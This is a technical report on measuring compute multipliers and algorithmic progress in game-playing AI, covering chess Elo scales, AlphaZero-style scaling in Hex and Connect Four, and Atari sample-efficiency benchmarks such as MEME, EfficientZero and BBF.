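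Normalized Elo is meant to make the length of a test predictable. For nearly equal engines, the standard error after $N$ games is about $347/\sqrt{N}$, whatever the draw rate. For example, a 10,000-game test reported by NextChessMove has a 95% margin of 6.8 normalized points, which matches this formula. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the expected length of a test depends only on the limits chosen for it in normalized Elo, not on the draw rate or opening book.

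This doesn't make normalized Elo interchangeable between opening books. *Useful data* recommends another scale for that purpose, which the team calls normalized game-pair Elo:

$$G = 100 \log_{10} \frac{2W_2 + W_1}{2L_2 + L_1}.$$

$W_2$ is the number of pairs in which an engine won both games, and $W_1$ the number in which it won one and drew the other. $L_2$ and $L_1$ count the corresponding losses. The formula ignores level pairs. For Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 in the longer games, the published pair counts give the following leads at equal time:

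| Scale | Unbalanced openings | Balanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 164 | 72 |
| Normalized Elo | 494 | 178 |
| Normalized game-pair Elo | 221 | 205 |

Game-pair Elo also gives a straighter curve. From balanced openings, the first two doublings of Stockfish 14's time each cut Stockfish 17's lead by 52 game-pair points, and the third cut it by 53. At that rate, the full 205-point lead converts to a multiplier of 15, close to the team's figure of 16. But the scale depends on rare losses. Stockfish 17 lost 131 of nearly 36,000 pairs in that match, so it would probably have lost none in a 100-game match against the same opponent, and the formula would then have no finite value.

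The choice among these three scales affects the multiplier only when we use a slope to convert a gap, and then the gap and the slope must be on the same scale.

### How highly a perfect player would be rated

Nobody has solved chess, so estimates of a perfect player's rating rely on indirect methods. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, which gives ratings as of 2020, mentions no known upper limit to performance.

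A theoretical argument in favour of a limit comes from Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Suppose that an engine with rating $R$ can draw at least a share $d$ of its games against any opponent, including a perfect one. Even if it loses all the others, it scores $d/2$. The Elo formula then implies that no opponent can earn a rating from these games higher than

$$R + 400 \log_{10}\frac{2-d}{d}.$$

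An engine that could draw half its games against a perfect player would be at most 191 Elo points below that player. If it could draw 90%, the difference would be at most 35 points.

The weak part of this argument is the value of $d$, because we can only test engines against existing opponents. A stronger player could learn to exploit an engine that always makes the same mistake, so Regan suggests that the engine may need to vary its play by sometimes choosing slightly inferior moves. The limit also depends on the openings. An engine that almost never loses from a balanced position might often lose from the worse side of an unbalanced one, which would lower $d$ and raise the limit. Regan expects the limit to be higher in Go, where games are longer and small differences can decide who wins.

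Regan also rates players by their moves instead of their results. His method compares each move with the analysis of a strong engine, Rybka 3, and uses thousands of human games to convert move quality into a rating. The method is less suited to estimating the rating of a player who makes no errors, because Rybka isn't perfect and a better move than its own would look like a mistake. Regan warns that the ratings lose resolution somewhere above 3000. For example, the engine Jonny gets 2970 for its games in the 2015 world computer championship, below the 3160 that Hydra gets for a match ten years earlier.

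Perfect play is known for chess endgames with up to seven pieces. Regan describes tables, about 140 terabytes in size, that contain the best result for every such position. In Stockfish's tests, access to six-piece tables added about 16 Elo points to versions 7 to 11 but less than 3 to version 15. Newer versions therefore lose very little by playing these endings without the tables, but this doesn't show how well they play positions with more pieces.

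Other estimates extend the trends of existing engines. Kominek puts the limit at about 4000, where his Stockfish curves flatten. That figure applies to games from Chess 324, a set of shuffled starting positions, on a scale set from CCRL ratings. He expects a lower limit on CCRL itself, where the openings are balanced. Graham Laight, a participant in Banks's thread *Progress over the last 18 years*, estimated in 2024 from the rise in draw rates with rating that a player becomes unbeatable at about 4200. In 2025 he put the limit at about 4500.

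Kominek's and Laight's methods can both make an engine's own limit look like the limit of chess. Kominek's Stockfish curves could also flatten because the engine itself has plateaued, as Cscuile's Leela network did. Laight's method has trouble with matches such as Uski's because two similar engines can draw every game at their current level. Laight thought Stockfish was still more than 500 points from the limit of chess.

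An earlier extrapolation was also too optimistic. In 1990 the developers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies with extensions beyond 30. A 1998 chart that Regan describes puts Deep Blue at 13 plies and only 2700 to 2750, well below the earlier trend. The projection was for a particular search depth, not perfect play, but it shows how misleading an Elo trend can be when extended beyond the data.

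The rating scales differ enough to matter. Laight put Stockfish at about 3640 on CCRL in late 2024, while Pohl's list fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854. A limit of 4000 would be about 360 points away on the first scale and 146 on the second.

Such a limit on Elo does not cap the compute multiplier. Programmers could in principle match the 2024 Stockfish with a ten-thousandth of the compute, which would be a multiplier of 10,000 with no gain in Elo. At 70 points per doubling, however, the conversion formula turns the 360 points into a maximum multiplier of 35. To measure the larger multiplier, a tester would have to reduce the new engine's compute until the two engines played equally well. If they still drew nearly every game, the tester could give both engines less time, but would then be measuring the multiplier at a lower level of play. For Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, the multiplier falls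 from about 16 in one-minute games to 6 in ten-second games.

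## Training AlphaZero-style programs at many compute levels

Nobody knows how far the best chess engines are from perfect play, but we can measure the distance in some smaller games because conventional programs already play them perfectly. Researchers have used these games to study training compute, which the chess experiments left out. They trained many agents with different amounts of compute, then plotted rating against compute from random play to perfect play.

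The agents learn in the same way as AlphaZero. A neural network starts with random weights. For any position, it outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried, and the network evaluates each new position. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays many games against itself this way, then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The better network improves the search in the next round of games, and the cycle repeats.

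### The compute frontier in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. The board can be any size, so researchers can make the game harder without changing its rules.

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them using about 700 million games. The best snapshots also played MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set the rating for perfect play to zero, so anything weaker has a negative rating.

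As training continues, a single network's rating follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near the level of random play, then rises, then levels off. Jones took the best rating that any network reached at each amount of compute. The resulting compute frontier has a floor at random play, a straight incline and a ceiling at zero. On the incline, a board with $b$ rows and a training budget of $C$ FLOP give a rating of about

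$$\text{Elo} = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400.$$

Ten times the compute adds 510 Elo points, which the paper rounds to 500. Adding a row to the board lowers the rating by 430 points, so keeping the same rating takes about 7 times as much compute ($10^{430/510}$). Perfect play takes about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP on a 3×3 board and $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ on a 9×9 board.

The incline is also much longer on larger boards. The fitted floor is 240 points below perfect play on 3×3 and 1,860 points below it on 9×9. Climbing from floor to ceiling therefore takes 3 times the compute on the smallest board and about 4,400 times on the largest. (The paper's text says that the distance grows by 500 points per row, but its fitted value is 270, which agrees better with the gap of roughly 2,000 points that it reports for 9×9.)

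Frontiers fitted to the small boards predicted those of the larger boards well, and the predictions improved as Jones added more board sizes. This supports using a single slope for all board sizes, as the formula does.

Elo ratings can mislead when agents beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. As a check, Jones rated the agents again using only their games against one top agent. The slope rose from 510 to 600 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, and the estimated compute needed for an extra row rose from 7 to almost 10 times as much. These results were noisier because each agent played 64,000 games against the top agent, and an agent rated 2,000 points lower wins only about one game in 100,000.

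### Twice the compute and two-thirds of the games

Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. This matches a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time.

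More generally, a player's chance of winning is its share of all the numbers drawn. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with playing strength equal to compute, so the exponent is exactly 1 and ten times the compute adds 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for a program that makes several independent attempts at a problem and keeps the best one, and uses 400 points as a baseline for AI coding agents. With results pooled across all tasks, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens (the units of text they process) at smaller budgets, but all of them gained less than that at the largest budgets.

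Jones measured a steeper slope than the rule predicts. It implies an exponent of about 1.3, the figure Neumann and Gros calculate for Hex, so a player with 1.7 times its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the games.

The discrepancy hardly matters for small gains. A 100-point gain converts to a compute multiplier of 1.6 with the measured slope and 1.8 with the rule. But over the full 1,860 points between random and perfect play on a 9×9 board, the rule gives a multiplier of 45,000 instead of 4,400. The discrepancy also means that the random-number model doesn't fully explain Hex, since extra training helped more than extra independent draws would. Jones suggested that each agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but would consider the match a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

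### Connect Four and Pentago

Connect Four and Pentago didn't match the rule either. In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate a quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. Neumann and Gros trained networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

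In both games, the playing strength of the best agent at each compute level grew as compute to the power 0.55, until the agents approached perfect play. Before that point, ten times the compute therefore adds 220 Elo points. The exponents hardly changed when Neumann and Gros averaged the six runs instead of taking the best, so the result doesn't depend on a few lucky runs.

To stay on the frontier, an agent needs a larger network as its compute grows. In Connect Four, strength grew as the number of network parameters to the power 0.88 when training compute was plentiful. Dividing the exponent for compute, 0.55, by 0.88 shows that the best network size grows as compute to the power of about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 4 times as large, and the remaining factor of 2.4 goes into training it for longer. A network can still improve a lot after it leaves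 the frontier, but a larger one would make better use of the extra compute.

The old method will need more compute to match the new program if we keep training its original network than if we also let the network grow. Holding the size fixed therefore makes the compute multiplier too large, and near the network's limit the multiplier could be enormous.

A third game, Oware, had an exponent of only 0.37. Players move seeds around a row of pits and capture them. The largest Oware networks failed to train properly and played worse than the medium-sized ones, so a better training setup might have given a higher exponent. The next table converts each slope into compute multipliers:

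| Game or rule | Exponent | Elo per doubling of training compute | Multiplier for 100 points | Multiplier for 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, rated against one top agent | 1.5 | 181 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Hex, rated against all agents | 1.3 | 154 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Two-thirds rule | 1 | 120 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 66 | 2.8 | 190 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 45 | 4.7 | 2,400 |

A gain of 500 Elo points corresponds to 10 times the training compute in Hex and 190 times in Connect Four. Elo gains alone are therefore not enough to compare progress in two games, even when the same basic algorithm plays both. Connect Four's 66 points per doubling of training compute is close to the usual 70 for chess engines only by coincidence, because the chess figure is per doubling of search compute.

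### Why the slopes differ

Neumann and Gros say it is unclear why their results differ from those for Hex, but suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks may be the cause. They varied the width of their networks but kept the number of layers the same, while Jones varied both.

The type of game doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation. Connect Four and Pentago have the same exponent, even though a player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. In Hex, one slope fits boards that differ by a factor of more than 100,000 in the compute needed for perfect play. So difficulty alone doesn't determine the slope, though some other feature of Hex might.

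Draws are one such feature. They are possible in Connect Four and Pentago but not in Hex, and the Stockfish tests showed that frequent draws reduce Elo differences. Neither paper measures how much of the gap is due to draws.

Another plausible reason is tuning. Jones adapted the training procedure to small boards and small networks, and found that the search worked best when it gave much less weight to the network's suggested moves than earlier programs did. Neumann and Gros mostly kept the default settings of a public software package to make their results more general. They warn that tuning could change their exponents, and note that researchers later corrected the exponents for language models by improving a training setting.

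Differences in how the papers count compute are a less likely cause, because omitting compute that is always the same share of the total shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. Telling the other explanations apart would require training both kinds of network on the same game, with the same tuning.

The slope also depends on how the agents play their test games. Neumann and Gros add some randomness to each agent's choice of moves, since otherwise two agents would repeat the same game. In their 2024 paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, they varied this randomness for Connect Four agents that had already finished training, and the exponent for network size was smaller when the agents played more randomly. A test setting can therefore change the Elo value of a doubling without any change to training.

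An agent's Elo rating also depends on the other agents in the pool. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of unchanged agents changed significantly when different agents joined the pool. The paper therefore treats Elo as supplementary information and warns against comparing ratings between papers.

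Despite these problems, researchers now commonly describe training results by fitting a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) even fits one to single-agent tasks by turning the agents' scores into simulated matches.

### Network loss and playing strength

It would be convenient to measure game-playing networks by their loss, as researchers do with language models, and avoid Elo. Neumann and Gros tested this in Connect Four. They generated positions by playing random moves, then used a solver to label each one with its true result and best moves.

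Loss on these positions was a poor guide to playing strength. Larger networks played far better, but their error in predicting the result changed little with size, falling at first and then rising. Error in predicting the best moves fell with size but stayed far from the minimum, and the smaller networks did worse than if they had given every legal move the same probability. Matching networks by their error in predicting results could make a small and a large network look equal even though the large one would win most games between them.

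In their 2024 paper, Neumann and Gros repeated the test with positions from the agents' own training games. This time, the larger networks predicted the true results significantly better, so the choice of positions probably explains much of the earlier failure. Random moves produce many positions that strong players rarely reach, and predicting results accurately from those positions doesn't help win games. Neumann and Gros still consider loss only a proxy for performance and think its relationship with Elo is complicated.

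### Where the power law might come from

Neumann and Gros also looked for the origin of the power law by counting how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common position occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Words in ordinary text follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law. In board games it arises mainly because every game passes through the opening position and then games branch into more and more possible positions. Even random play produces roughly this pattern.

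One theory of language models uses Zipf's law to explain why loss falls as a power of model size. It assumes that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A larger model learns more skills, but each additional one is useful less often than the last, so it reduces the average loss by less.

The Connect Four agents partly fit this theory. Their errors were smallest on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and take a solver the longest to work out. However, the errors increased gradually with rarity, while the theory predicts a sharp jump between learned and unlearned skills. Changing the randomness of play changed both the frequency pattern and the exponent for network size, but the relationship between them wasn't the straight line that the theory predicts for language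 models. Neumann and Gros conclude that no complete theory yet connects the frequency of positions to Elo. The power law is therefore still an empirical pattern, with no theoretical guarantee that it continues beyond the range of compute researchers have tested.

In Oware and checkers, the scaling trend breaks down before play is perfect, and beyond a certain size, larger networks get weaker. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many games end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common. The largest Oware networks became better at predicting these late positions but worse at predicting the openings, where a mistake matters more. Neumann and Gros had previously attributed the Oware failures to the network's input format. In the later paper, they propose that the large networks forgot what they had learned about openings as the likely results of those positions changed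 during training. Oware networks trained with different settings kept improving to higher ratings, so the game alone doesn't determine where the trend breaks down.

### Exchanging training for search

The Hex results so far all used a search of 64 nodes per move. Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move for agents trained on the 9×9 board. An agent with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating, until the search reached its minimum of one node.

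A training multiplier of 10 in 9×9 Hex is therefore equivalent to a search multiplier of 15, and a training multiplier of 100 to a search multiplier of 225. If ten times the training adds 510 Elo points, 15 times the search should add the same amount, or about 130 points per doubling of search. But each agent's rating eventually levels off as its search grows, and after that more search can't replace more training. Fogelson and colleagues point out that nothing in the definition of Elo requires this plateau, so it is a finding about these agents.

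The rate of exchange is unlikely to be the same in every game or at every level of search. The AlphaZero-style chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* had the following ratings:

| Searches per move | Rating | Elo per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The first gain is close to the 130 points estimated for Hex, but the later ones are much smaller. A fixed exchange rate between training and search would require the gain from training to shrink at the same pace. Training had diminishing returns in this project, and its author, Braun, expected further training to add tens of points rather than hundreds. But he didn't measure how much search each increase in training could replace.

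We can't use the Hex rate to convert chess multipliers from search compute to training compute. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much search compute to match Stockfish 13. At the Hex rate, this would equal 19 times the training compute, but Stockfish 3 has no neural network to train.

A developer uses training compute once but search compute on every move. One of the networks that can learn perfect 9×9 Hex needs about 500,000 FLOP to evaluate a position. Suppose we increase its training from $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP and reduce its search from 64 nodes to 4. If the network stays the same size, the extra training takes $9 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP and saves about $3 \times 10^7$ FLOP per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 300 million moves. Jones had thought of search compute as much "cheaper" than training compute, so he was surprised at first that one could easily replace the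 other. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

Network size also complicates the comparison. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same search compute, larger networks did better only up to a point, because a larger network uses more compute per evaluation and can therefore run fewer searches.

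Even for search alone, the multiplier depends on whether we count arithmetic or time. Braun trained a chess network to imitate one 13 times its size. With 64 searches per move each, the small network was 291 Elo points weaker. It matched the large network when it had 850 searches to the large network's 64, which required the same amount of arithmetic from both. The multiplier in arithmetic is therefore about 1. But in the time the large network took for 64 searches, the small one could complete only 186, and it was still 166 points weaker. If its speed stayed constant, it would need about 4.6 times as long as the large network to match it, so the multiplier in processor time is about 4.6.

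DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* plots Elo against thinking time per move for AlphaZero and its opponents. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did in chess or Elmo did in shogi, so its advantage, measured as a multiplier in thinking time, grew as the games became slower. This multiplier isn't a ratio of FLOP, because AlphaZero ran on specialized chips and its opponents ran on ordinary processors. The curves also leave out the compute used to train AlphaZero.

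### Comparing training compute at equal strength

Some comparisons between Go programs avoid Elo conversion by measuring how much training each program needed to reach a given strength. David Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports a 50-fold reduction in computation over comparable methods. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* attributes the reduction to changes in KataGo's search, training and network design.

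Converting that factor of 50 into Elo would only add uncertainty, because neither the Hex slope nor the Connect Four slope comes from Go. The factor would correspond to about 870 points at the Hex slope and 370 at the Connect Four slope.

Hernandez and Brown also needed no slope to compare AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, which matched it with an eighth of the training compute. The two programs are very similar. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero updates its network continually, while AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the old one. AlphaZero also doesn't use the symmetries of the Go board. The textbook notes that the AlphaZero paper gives no other reasons for the difference in performance.

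The published training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are nearly flat for a long stretch at the end. Neumann and Gros take this as a sign that the networks were too small for the compute spent on them. If the Connect Four and Pentago results also applied to Go, the best networks for those budgets would have been up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros caution that Go is a much bigger game and that DeepMind used a different type of network. The flat curves also make the eightfold saving sensitive to the chosen target, as with AlexNet. A slightly lower target could greatly reduce the compute AlphaGo Zero needed, although it would reduce AlphaZero's as well.

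A more recent comparison held the training budget equal instead of the strength. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, the KLENT method won every evaluation game of 19×19 Go against an AlphaZero agent trained with the same simulator budget. This is strong evidence that KLENT used the budget better, but a perfect score, like Stockfish's against Rebel, gives no estimate of the compute multiplier. Estimating it would require continuing to train AlphaZero until it won half the games, and counting FLOP instead of simulator steps.

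## Atari scores and the compute behind them

Most published Atari results, like the KLENT comparison in Go, report how much an agent played during training but not how many FLOP it used.

The standard benchmark is a set of 57 Atari 2600 games, made up of the 49 used to test DQN and eight added for Double DQN. An agent learns each game separately and usually chooses a new action every fourth frame, so one step usually covers four frames. The usual budget is 200 million frames. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts this into 38.5 days of play at normal speed, and 100 billion frames into 52.7 years.

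Frames are a convenient unit because, unlike training time, they don't depend on the computer. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) reports that DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, while MuZero took 12 hours to process 20 billion in 2019. MuZero therefore processed 1,900 times as many frames per second. But DQN ran on one graphics processor and MuZero on tens of Google's specialized chips, so we can't infer the FLOP per frame from the speedup.

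Learning from fewer frames is also useful outside games. A simulated game is easy to run, but a robot that learns in the real world gathers experience slowly and can break. Even so, the most ambitious Atari projects used 450 times as many frames per game in 2020 as in 2015, doubling about every seven months.

### From frames to a multiplier

One way to get a multiplier from these records is to fix a score and compare how many frames two agents need to reach it. If the old agent needs 200 million frames and the new one needs 20 million, the multiplier in frames is 10. To convert it into a compute multiplier, we also need the compute $c$ that each agent spends per frame:

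$$M_{\text{compute}} = M_{\text{frames}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{new}}}.$$

If a new agent needs a tenth of the experience to reach the same score but uses five times as much compute per frame, its compute multiplier is only 2. If it uses twenty times as much, the multiplier is 0.5, so it is less compute-efficient than the old agent.

The other way is to fix the budget and compare scores, as with Double DQN's gain in *Zaxxon*. Converting the difference in scores into a multiplier requires a curve of the old agent's score against frames or compute.

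*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* proposes dividing an agent's score by the number of frames it used. This doesn't work as a compute multiplier, because scores don't rise in proportion to frames. DeepMind's agent MEME had a median score of 848% after 200 million frames and 1,185% after a billion, so by this measure the same agent is 3.6 times as efficient at 200 million frames as at a billion.

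### Doubling times for sample efficiency

Dorner used the fixed-score method on agents published from 2015 onwards. He collected training curves for 13 agents and read off how many frames each needed to reach the median human-normalized score of an older agent. The older agents were DQN, Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51, a 2017 agent that predicts a range of possible future scores instead of only their average. For each publication date, he recorded the best sample efficiency so far, then fitted an exponential trend.

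He also tried two other fits. One used only the results that set a new record, and the other gave equal weight to every day up to August 2020. The table shows the estimated time for sample efficiency to double, in months:

| Score to reach | Main estimate | New records only | Every day to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
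| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

The main estimates give yearly improvements of 1.6 to 2.3 times, but for C51 the other two fits give about 1,000 times and 1.2 times a year. The record for reaching C51's score changed only once in three years, so the first of these fits reflects a sudden jump and the second a long period without progress. The DQN threshold is more reliable because its record changed more often.

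The published curves behind that estimate rarely reached the scores that the papers reported as final results, and the shortfall was second largest for DQN. This may make DQN look slower to learn than it was and so exaggerate later progress. But the estimate may also miss some progress, because Dorner couldn't find a suitable curve for MuZero, which had a median score of 731% after 200 million frames.

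Most developers of the older agents chose settings to get a high final score and had little reason to save frames. When researchers retuned Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines six improvements to DQN, its sample efficiency with very little data improved more than tenfold. Some of the measured progress could therefore come from tuning agents to use fewer frames rather than from new algorithms.

The retuned Rainbow also shows why the number of frames doesn't measure compute. The main change was to update the network more often per frame, and one version used 32 times as much compute per frame. At that rate, training on a tenth as many frames would still more than triple the total compute.

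Dorner thought that such increases were usually much smaller, and the versions of DQN that dominate his comparison all have networks of the same size. His doubling times are therefore a better guide to compute than they would be for later agents. They are also similar to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for the compute needed to match AlexNet. But Dorner didn't measure compute for each agent, so the similarity is only suggestive.

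He also found that the best median score doubled every 12 months with unlimited frames and every 23 months with 200 million. He took this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames. That share depends on whether progress is measured in logarithms or percentage points. After five years at those rates, the unlimited record would be 32 times its starting value and the 200-million-frame record 6 times. The 200-million-frame record would account for about half of the total gain in logarithms but only 16% of it in percentage points. A multiplier based on matching scores would not depend on this choice of scale.

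### Agent57 and MEME

DeepMind's Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. According to *Agent57*, MuZero had done so in 51 games and R2D2 in 52, and both often learned almost nothing in the rest. Some of these games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, can require hundreds of actions before the first reward. *Skiing* gives the reward only at the end, so the agent has to work out which earlier moves slowed it down.

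Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human reference everywhere, and its successor MEME needed 390 million. The ratio is the 200 in the title of *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. It compares how long each agent took to pass the reference in its slowest game. Comparing the agents game by game gives different multipliers:

| Comparison | Multiplier in frames |
|---|---|
| *Road Runner*, the smallest saving | 9 |
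| Median game | 35 |
| Average over games | 63 |
| All 57 games above the human reference | 200 |
| *Skiing*, the largest saving | 721 |

None of these is wrong, but 35 is more useful than 200 for someone who cares about a typical game. The multipliers also apply only at the human reference level. Agent57 had a median score of 1,933% after 90 billion frames, while MEME had reached 1,185% by the end of its one-billion-frame run. We know only that MEME would need more than a billion frames to match Agent57's final median, if it could match it at all.

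To estimate the saving in compute, we need to know how much compute each agent used per frame. Each second, MEME's training system collected about 12,970 frames and made 3.8 network updates. At that rate, 390 million frames take a little over 8 hours and about 114,000 updates. Each update used 64 sequences of 160 steps, so training used each step about 12 times on average.

MEME reused its experience more than Agent57 did, which by itself makes the saving in compute smaller than the saving in frames. MEME's deeper network also takes more compute, but MEME saves some by sharing most of that network between two calculations that Agent57 did with separate networks. We can't calculate a compute multiplier without the corresponding figures for Agent57.

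In MEME, doubling reuse from 3 to 6 samples per stored sequence saved many frames. Going from 6 to 10 still helped in games such as *Pitfall!*, but it saved fewer frames, so each unit of training time brought much less improvement.

### The 100,000-step benchmark

A second Atari benchmark fixes the budget at 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. This is a little under two hours of play, about as long as the professional tester practised before setting the human scores. Researchers left out the games that are hardest to explore. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* criticizes the small budget for encouraging work on easy games, because an agent is unlikely to learn anything useful about the hard ones in two hours.

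*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference on both the mean and the median within this budget. It is a version of MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead. The main addition trains the model to predict what the game will look like after each action, which gives it much more to learn from than the score alone. With the same number of frames, the mean rose from 56% for MuZero to 194% for EfficientZero, and the median from 23% to 109%.

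Comparing EfficientZero with DQN gives a rough multiplier in frames. With 500 times as many frames, DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games. Its median was still lower than EfficientZero's, but its mean was higher. EfficientZero's multiplier in frames is therefore above 500 if we match the agents by their medians and below 500 if we match them by their means.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, matched EfficientZero's performance with an agent called BBF, which doesn't search or plan ahead. They also reported the hardware that several agents used to learn one game:

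| Agent | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | half a GPU for 10 hours | 5 |
| SR-SPR, BBF's predecessor | a quarter of a GPU for 24 hours | 6 |
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs for 8.5 hours, plus 512 processor cores | 34 |
| IRIS | half a GPU for a week | 84 |

All four agents trained on 400,000 frames, but their GPU time differs by up to a factor of 17. BBF and EfficientZero performed about equally well, so BBF's multiplier over EfficientZero is about 1 in frames and nearly 7 in GPU-hours. Schwarzer and colleagues give a more cautious figure of at least 4. Neither figure includes EfficientZero's 512 processor cores, and GPU-hours are only a rough substitute for FLOP.

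### More updates for each frame

BBF needs fewer frames partly because it trains more on each one. DQN and Rainbow update their networks once every four steps. A later version of Rainbow for small budgets makes one update per step, BBF makes eight, and SR-SPR makes up to sixteen. EfficientZero makes 1.2, but each of its updates uses eight times as much data as one of BBF's.

Extra updates eventually harm most agents because the network fits its early experience too closely. BBF and SR-SPR counter this by periodically resetting parts of the network and retraining them on the stored frames. This lets them keep improving with more updates, though the extra updates require more compute.

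Schwarzer and colleagues report enough matched results to compare frames with updates. The table uses their tests on 55 games, in which the console sometimes repeats the agent's previous action:

| Performance to match | Older agent's steps | BBF's steps | BBF's updates per step | Multiplier in frames | Multiplier in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's final score | 50 million | 100,000 | 8 | 500 | 16 |
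| DQN's final score | 50 million | under 200,000 | 2 | over 250 | over 31 |
| Rainbow after 20 million steps | 20 million | 1 million | 2 | 20 | 2.5 |

The two versions of BBF in the first two rows reach about the same score, but the one with eight updates per step needs about half as many frames and at least twice as many updates.

Even the last column overstates how much compute BBF saves, because each BBF update takes more compute. Every layer of BBF's 15-layer network is four times its usual width, and making two neighbouring layers four times as wide multiplies the arithmetic between them by 16. BBF could therefore use as much compute as DQN to reach the same score, and it probably uses more than Rainbow in the last row. We would need the FLOP per update to be sure.

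The factor of 500 in frames is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Schwarzer and colleagues say that BBF after two hours of play roughly matches DQN after 256 hours, which is a factor of 128. Both descriptions could be accurate if DQN's score barely changed between 256 hours and the end of its training at about 925 hours. In that case, a small change in the target would change the multiplier a lot, as it did for AlexNet.

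The choice of games seems to matter less here. BBF and DQN both scored much lower on the 29 games outside the 100,000-step benchmark than on the 26 games in it. In both groups, BBF roughly matched a DQN agent trained on 500 times as many frames.

### How averaging changes the answer

A multiplier for a whole set of games depends on how we combine the scores. Suppose an old agent scores 50%, 80% and 1,000% in three games, and a new one scores 50%, 80% and 2,000%. The mean rises from 377% to 710%, but the median stays at 80%. If we cap every score at 100% before averaging, the mean stays at 77%.

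The old agent already matches the new one on the median and the capped mean, so neither measure gives a gain to convert into compute. To match it on the ordinary mean, the old agent has to gain another 1,000 percentage points in total across the games. The multiplier may be modest if extra compute can raise its score in the third game. If it can improve only in the first two games, it would need enormous scores there, and the multiplier may be huge or undefined.

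Real results show the same effect. The next table compares EfficientZero with SPR, the previous leader on the 100,000-step benchmark. It includes the interquartile mean, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed for these benchmarks in 2021 as an alternative to the mean and median. The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Researchers normally calculate it from individual training runs, but we calculated the last two rows from the average score for each game that Ye and colleagues reported.

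| Way of combining 26 games | SPR | EfficientZero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 194% | 2.8 |
| Median | 42% | 109% | 2.6 |
| Interquartile mean | 45% | 105% | 2.3 |
| Mean with scores capped at 100% | 48% | 63% | 1.3 |

*Breakout* contributes 55 of the 194 points in EfficientZero's mean. Doubling its *Breakout* score would raise the mean to about 250% and leave the other three rows unchanged. The capped mean improves much less because most of EfficientZero's gains were above the human reference, and it still scored less than half as much as the tester in 11 of the 26 games.

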